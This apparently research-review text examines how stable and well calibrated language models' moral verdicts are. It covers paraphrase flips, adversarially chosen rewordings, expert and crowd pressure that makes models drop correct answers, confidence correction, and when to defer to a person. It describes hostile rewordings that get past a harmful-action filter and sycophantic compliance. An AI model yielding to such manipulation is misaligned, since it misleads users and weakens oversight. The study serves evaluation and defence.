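Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found an overall flip rate of 19.4%. They compare this with 12.4% for the main models on all 11 altered versions, but they tested the reasoning models on a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which biases the comparison against them. The result shows that plenty of instability remained with reasoning, not that reasoning increased it.

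### Changes that should move the verdict

As a control, Chandak and colleagues also reversed the ethical content of the key sentences. The models then changed their recommendations in 23% of cases, well above the rate for paraphrases, so they were responding to content. It's hard to say whether 23% is too low without knowing how many physicians would have changed their recommendations.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares models with humans. In its scenarios, someone decides whether to break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. The paper changes the scenarios in three ways that give the person more reason to break the rule: making the hostages the person's own family, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent.

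In a survey of 132 people on 20 scenarios, the share who chose to break the rule rose by 12.2 percentage points for the family version, 10.5 for the emotional version and 8.3 for the version about consequences. Most of the 22 models shifted in the same direction, typically by 5 to 15 points. A tester who counted these shifts as inconsistency would penalise models for shifts that people also show.

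On average, the models responded most to consequences, while people responded most to family. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original scenarios, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 for the family version. Survey noise could explain part of this weak correlation. If participants were spread evenly over the four versions, each version of a scenario had about 33 votes, and the standard error of the human shift on one scenario was up to 0.12, as large as the average shift.

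Flips are a crude measure for this control. A model flips if its probability of breaking the rule rises from 0.45 to 0.57, but not if it rises from 0.70 to 0.82, although both changes are 0.12. For changes in moral content, the tester should compare the change in the model's confidence with the change in the human vote share. Rewording that is meant to mislead the model or that adds social pressure needs a separate test.

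### Whether low confidence predicts flips

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 200 posts to test whether low confidence identifies the verdicts that would flip. If it did, a tester could skip the paraphrases. They scored the spread of each model's repeated answers with an entropy that is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when the five verdicts are equally common. They then counted how often the verdicts on altered versions of a post differed from the verdict on the original post.

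Posts with more varied answers, as measured by entropy, flipped more often. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. Depending on the model, the predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

Much of this increase would occur without any rewording. If the answers are split between two verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 means a split of about 66% to 34%, and two identical runs would disagree about 45% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, the split is about 98% to 2%, and identical runs would disagree about 3% of the time. After subtracting these baselines, there is no clear effect of rewording on the uncertain posts, but there is an effect of 12 to 22 percentage points on the confident ones.

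This is a rough calculation from fitted curves, but it limits what the study can support. Low agreement between repeated answers predicts which verdicts will change, but the study doesn't show that it predicts which ones will change because of the wording. A verdict that a model repeats 98% of the time can still change when the question is reworded.

A model's written reasoning may also help show when its verdict is likely to change with the instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared a reasoning model's verdicts under three sets of instructions and looked for passages in which it re-checked its conclusion or considered an alternative. The verdicts agreed on 37.9% of scenarios where such passages appeared under all three sets, compared with 76.2% where none appeared.

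The study didn't test token probability or stated confidence. To test them, one could group cases by the model's confidence under the original wording, then compare each group's flip rate after rephrasing with its retest baseline. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* collected a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with every verdict, but its paraphrase pairs produced only six flips across all models and modes, too few for this analysis.

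### Stable verdicts that are no better

Training can lower the flip rate without improving the verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma 4 model argue 156 dilemmas from classic literature. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it preferred. After training, reversing the order of the options flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios, down from 14.3%.

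The training reduced order flips but didn't improve the model's judgment to match. On a set of everyday advice posts, the model took the narrator's side, whichever side of the conflict was narrating, 44.0% of the time, barely down from 45.3%. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers trained only one size of model, once per configuration, but two variations on the training also reduced order flips without reducing how often the model sided with the narrator.

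The stability didn't extend to every task. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. So a low flip rate on one kind of question is weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

Prompts can produce the same effect without training. Showing the untrained model four arbitrary worked examples cut its order flips to 4.3%, but it then sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time. Four examples chosen for the purpose lowered these rates to 2.1% and 26.8%, but made the model accept the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

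A model's confidence can survive rephrasing and still be far too high. Chandak and colleagues asked 12 models about each of 50 clinical dilemmas ten times at a temperature of 1, and 11 of the models gave the same recommendation every time on at least half the cases. In 24 of the cases, neither recommendation won more than 70% support among 25 physicians. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided physicians most. If a model gives the same recommendation all ten times on a case where at most 70% of physicians agree with it, its 100% agreement rate overestimates the share of physicians who agree by at least 30 percentage points, even if rewording the case doesn't change the recommendation.

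## Testing confidence on unusual and adversarial scenarios

A model can be well calibrated on everyday acts and still be overconfident about rare ones, or about cases that someone chose or reworded to make it fail. The overall calibration error may barely reflect this. If 5% of a test's cases are unusual and the model is overconfident by 0.3 on them, they add at most 0.015 to the overall error. Testers therefore need to score these cases separately.

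### Three kinds of hard case

Some situations, such as ignoring a friend's call because of a vow of silence, are hard because the model's training examples contain little like them. A model's confidence depends on the gap between its scores for the verdicts, and nothing in that calculation lowers confidence when a case is unfamiliar. The familiar words "ignores a friend's call" can produce a large gap in favour of "rude", even if most people would excuse the person because of the vow. Something similar may explain why Delphi condemned harmless but unusual acts such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

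Testers include other cases because models failed on them, which can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 0.9 confidence to 1,000 verdicts and 900 of them match the human standard, so it is perfectly calibrated. A tester who keeps all 100 mismatches but only 100 of the matches will find 50% agreement at 0.9 confidence, and the model will appear overconfident by 0.4.

Finally, someone may choose wording or add social pressure to change the model's verdict. Unlike an innocent paraphrase, a hostile one uses words that the model associates with the wrong verdict. If those words shift the model's scores far enough, the model will give the wrong verdict with high confidence.

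A fall in accuracy on hard cases doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75% and mean confidence falls from 96% to 76%, the model is overconfident by one percentage point both before and after. If mean confidence stays at 96%, overconfidence rises to 21 points. Testers need to measure both accuracy and confidence, but several well-known tests of hard moral cases report only accuracy.

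### ETHICS and its hard test set

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes something they did, and the model predicts whether they clearly shouldn't have done it. The researchers kept a short example only if at least four of five workers agreed on its label. They took longer ones from forum posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

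ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one. The researchers chose the hard examples by adversarial filtration, which removes examples that models can get right from superficial cues:

1. Split the candidate examples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, on the 80% and record their loss on each test example.
3. Repeat this five times with different splits, so that every example gets a loss from both models.
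4. Average the two losses, and put the examples with the highest averages in the hard test set.
5. Take a sample of the remaining examples, check again that people agree on the labels, and use the result as the ordinary test set.

The table gives accuracy on the commonsense part, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers trained the first four models on ETHICS but gave GPT-3 only a few examples in its prompt.

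| Model | Ordinary test set | Hard test set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 37.8 |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 37.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 27.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 26.1 |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% | 66.0% | 7.3 |

GPT-3 had the lowest score on the ordinary set and the highest on the hard set. This is probably because the two filter models are smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the filter selected examples that models in those families tend to get wrong. Label errors may also explain some of the drop in scores on the hard set, since the researchers describe the second label check only for the ordinary set.

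The filter also tends to select cases that the filter models get confidently wrong, because those have the highest loss. A model similar to the filter models will therefore probably look more overconfident on the hard set than it is on ordinary cases.

These scores measure only accuracy, so they are weak evidence about calibration. With two possible verdicts, a model's confidence in the one it chooses is always at least 0.5. BERT-base was 48.7% accurate on the hard set, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by anywhere from 0.01 to 0.51.

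In a separate test, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether the models were less confident on contested stories than on clear ones. They collected about 1,000 forum stories on which voters were split between 40/60 and 60/40. Confidence was a poor way to tell these from clear stories, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56 for ALBERT, 0.58 for BERT-large and 0.69 for RoBERTa-large, where 0.5 is chance.

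They also give examples in which changing a single word flipped BERT-base's verdict. The model gave a 37% probability that the narrator was clearly wrong to have "advised" a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but 63% if the narrator had "commanded" it. In a version that named the woman, changing "Lauren" to "Ruth" lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. The model's confidence in its verdict never exceeded 63%, so a cutoff of 90% would have sent all four versions to a person. Flips at high confidence are more dangerous because such a cutoff would miss them.

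### Rewordings written to mislead a model

*Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Imbue, shows that average accuracy can be misleading. The researchers used a new prompting method to get GPT-3 to label a subset of ETHICS more accurately than human workers did. They then looked for small rewordings that would make it fail, and easily found some that made harmless acts sound bad or bad acts sound harmless without really changing what happened.

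Comparing models with people requires care because they make different kinds of errors. According to Imbue's *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a summary of the study, people sometimes misread a scenario or clicked the wrong button. Another person checking the same case is unlikely to repeat such a slip. But a rewording that causes a model to err can do the same to every copy of that model, and anyone who finds such a rewording can reuse it.

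The study also found that, in many of the reworded cases, larger models were more certain of the wrong answer, up to the size of GPT-3. This is evidence of confident mistakes, but it doesn't measure calibration, because the researchers searched for rewordings that produced wrong answers. To measure calibration, a tester would have to write all the rewordings before seeing any of the model's answers, then score every answer.

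In an update with the same title as the summary, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right. One mistake was judging it safe to poke someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is. The update doesn't give an accuracy figure or report the model's confidence.

The researchers wrote the rewordings to fool GPT-3, just as Hendrycks and colleagues used relatives of BERT to select their hard examples. GPT-4's improvement therefore doesn't show that it was hard to mislead. A fair test of a new model requires someone to put the same effort into finding rewordings that fool that model.

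### Small edits and stated confidence

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and stated confidence of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on ETHICS scenarios, using ten kinds of prompt. The models judged each scenario and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. The study is an exception to the gap described earlier in research on stated confidence, because it scores models' confidence in their moral verdicts against human labels.

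The number a model gives in this study is its confidence that the act is unacceptable. So if a model answers "acceptable" and gives 0.1, its confidence in its own verdict is 0.9. A tester who reuses the prompt has to make this conversion before calculating a calibration error.

To test robustness, the researchers made a small edit to each of 200 scenarios, and three of the researchers checked every pair. Half of the edits reverse the correct verdict, as when "put shampoo in her coffee" becomes "put sugar in her coffee". The other half leave it unchanged. A model therefore scores worse if it misses a morally relevant change or reacts to an irrelevant one.

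Accuracy was 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points lower on the edited scenarios in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and prompt. The exception was a combination in which Claude's accuracy was only 65.3% before the edits. Calibration error rose in 28 combinations and fell in 12, with changes ranging from −0.021 to +0.066. The table shows five of the 40 combinations.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Change in calibration error | Change in Brier score |
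|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to judge as a reasonable adult | 97.0% | 95.5% | +0.029 | +0.035 |
| GPT-4.1, worked examples with reasoning | 98.5% | 93.0% | −0.014 | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, question only | 96.5% | 91.0% | +0.025 | +0.032 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, told to judge as a reasonable adult | 97.0% | 90.0% | +0.065 | +0.054 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, worked examples | 97.0% | 91.0% | −0.021 | +0.035 |

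GPT-4.1's accuracy fell more with worked examples than with the role, but its calibration error shrank with the examples and grew with the role. Calibration error can shrink as accuracy falls if the model starts out underconfident. For example, if its mean confidence is 93% on both sets and its accuracy falls from 98.5% to 93%, the gap between confidence and accuracy closes.

The worked examples may have caused this underconfidence. Calibration error fell in seven of the eight combinations that used them, but in only five of the other 32. Some of the examples paired a clear verdict with moderate confidence, such as 0.75 for someone who burned toxic electronics, and the models may have copied this pattern. The Brier score got worse in all 12 combinations where calibration error fell, because that score also reflects the models' extra mistakes.

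The smallest falls in accuracy could be due to chance, since a score of 95% on 200 scenarios has a standard error of 1.5 points. These edits hurt performance much less than long, contested stories did. When GPT-4.1 was given only the question, its calibration error was 0.063 on ordinary ETHICS scenarios but 0.396 on *SCRUPLES*, where it chose among five verdicts and got 50.3% right.

The *SCRUPLES* figure needs checking. Thomas and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.054, but the square of the calibration error is 0.157, and a Brier score can't be lower than that if both are calculated on the same verdicts. They reduced the five *SCRUPLES* verdicts to two for calibration, so the two measures may use different sets of labels.

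### Pressure from experts and crowds

A user can also push a model towards a verdict without changing the scenario. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual ones, each with two options. They then asked each question again after a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents had chosen a particular option.

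The harmful compliance rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the note supports the wrong option. If a model correctly calls an act wrong, then calls it acceptable after reading that leading experts disagree, that counts as harmful compliance. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects when the note supports the right option.

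With the most strongly worded notes, harmful compliance averaged 37.1% on moral questions and 31.8% on factual ones. The paper's text says the moral rate was higher for all nine models, but its table shows it was lower for two small Llama models.

Kim and Flanigan then checked whether confident answers held up better. They grouped the answers by the model's token probability before it saw the note, using the seven models for which they had probabilities:

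| Confidence before the note | Harmful compliance, factual | Harmful compliance, moral |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Under pressure, models abandoned 41.2% of the correct answers they had given to moral questions with more than 0.9 confidence, whereas they rarely abandoned their most confident answers to factual questions. High confidence therefore seems to do little to keep models from changing their answers to moral questions.

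Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory. Their test of the difference above 0.9 gave a one-sided p-value of 0.078; the two-sided value would be 0.16. The test used six models, although they report seven in the text. The table also pools answers from models whose overall moral compliance ranged from 11.5% to 68.2%. If the most compliant models were also the most confident, their answers would raise the figure in the last row even if confidence made no difference within any one model.

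There is also reason to doubt the moral labels. Before the researchers applied any pressure, all nine models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on the moral questions, including GPT-4o at 48.6%. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, four models scored 88% to 95% on ETHICS when given only the question. Those tests used different items and models, but GPT-3 had already reached 73% on the commonsense part in 2020. The low scores suggest that something may have gone wrong when the researchers turned the examples into two-option questions.

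If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, one of the paper's main conclusions doesn't follow. Kim and Flanigan found nearly equal rates of harmful and beneficial compliance on moral questions (37.1% and 36.8%), and concluded that models can't tell good pressure from bad. But unrelated labels would sort the answers into "correct" and "wrong" at random, so the two rates would be nearly equal for any model. The 41.2% would still show that models often abandon confident verdicts, but not that those verdicts were correct.

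A model is sometimes right to change its verdict under pressure. When the human standard is the majority's view, a report that nearly everyone chose the other option is evidence for that option. Suppose a model has 0.95 confidence in its verdict and such reports are right 80% of the time, independently of the model's own evidence. The odds in favour of its verdict fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so it should lower its confidence to 0.83 but keep its verdict. It should switch only if such reports are right more than 95% of the time.

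Telling the models not to follow outside opinion without evidence cut harmful compliance on moral questions from 37.1% to 16.3%, but it also cut beneficial compliance from 36.8% to 17.2%. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before answering raised harmful compliance to 50.7%, so reasoning is not a reliable defence.

The study measured confidence only before the pressure, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the models were afterwards. A tester should record confidence both before and after. If a model switches from "rude" at 0.95 to "okay" at 0.55, a user can see that the new judgment is uncertain, but a switch to "okay" at 0.95 gives the user no warning.

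### Correcting confidence on ordinary and unusual cases

Testers often correct a model's confidence using cases with known human labels. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores z by one number, τ, before the softmax:

corrected probabilities = softmax(z / τ)

The tester chooses the τ that gives the lowest calibration error or log loss on the labelled cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fitted τ on 1,000 factual questions and applied it to another 1,000 from the same dataset.

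Isotonic correction is more flexible. It replaces each level of confidence with the rate of agreement observed there, provided that the corrected values never fall as the original ones rise. Suppose a tester has 100 verdicts at each of four levels of confidence:

| Original confidence | Verdicts that match, out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 0.70 |
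| 0.9 | 90 | 0.90 |

The match rate drops from the 0.7 group to the 0.8 group, so the method merges them and gives both their average match rate. This method can correct errors that a single τ can't, such as underconfidence at 0.6 combined with overconfidence at 0.9, but it needs more labelled cases because it estimates a separate rate for each level.

Both methods work only if verdicts given with the same confidence match people's verdicts as often in later use as in the labelled cases. Suppose a model gives many verdicts with 0.99 confidence, and 95% of those on ordinary cases match people's, but only 70% of those on unusual cases do. Fitting temperature scaling on the ordinary cases gives a temperature τ of about 1.56, which lowers 0.99 to 0.95. The corrected confidence is right for the ordinary cases but still 0.25 too high for the unusual ones.

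Isotonic correction would produce the same error, because any method that uses only the original confidence has to adjust every 0.99 to the same value. Fitting it on an equal mix of the two kinds of case would turn 0.99 into 0.825, which is too low for one kind and too high for the other. The tester needs a separate correction for unusual cases and some way of recognising them that doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

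This argument follows from how the corrections work. None of the studies discussed here fitted a correction on ordinary moral cases and tested it on unusual ones, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

### When a model should ask a person

Miscalibration on unusual cases matters most when a system uses confidence to decide whether to act alone. Suppose a wrong verdict is 20 times as bad as having to ask a person. The model should then answer alone only when its true chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20, which means its chance of being right is above 0.95, and ask otherwise.

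When a reported confidence of 0.97 is accurate, answering alone has an expected loss of 0.6, compared with 1 for asking. If the model reports 0.97 but the true figure is 0.80, the expected loss from answering alone rises to 4. The reported confidence is above the threshold in both cases, so the rule fails without warning.

A few such cases can cancel the benefit of answering many ordinary ones alone. If a share x of the verdicts reported at 0.97 really have a 0.80 chance of being right, the average loss from answering alone is 0.6 + 3.4x. Once x is above about 12%, this exceeds the loss of 1 from asking a person, and asking a person about all of them would be better.

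These calculations assume that the person's verdict is right. That is reasonable where nearly everyone agrees, but on a contested act a second person might give a different verdict.

A tester needs at least 59 labelled cases to show with 95% confidence that the model's true rate of agreement with the human standard is above the 0.95 threshold, even if every verdict in the sample matches. A smaller sample can reveal a serious failure. In 50 unusual cases, a model that is right 80% of the time will make about ten mistakes, compared with one or two for a model that is right 97% of the time.

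Letting the model decide when to abstain doesn't avoid the problem, because a model that is wrongly confident about an unusual act will tend to answer when it should abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* let models decline to answer and found that they mostly did so when their confidence was low. Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when the researchers artificially strengthened its internal confidence signals, and more often when they weakened them.

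Hostile users make the 12% limit harder to rely on. A tester can estimate from past use how often rare situations occur, but someone who finds a rewording that produces a confident wrong verdict can submit it as often as they like. A tester working on a filter that blocks a software agent's harmful actions should also measure how much effort it takes to find such a rewording, and send the highest-stakes actions to a person however confident the model is.
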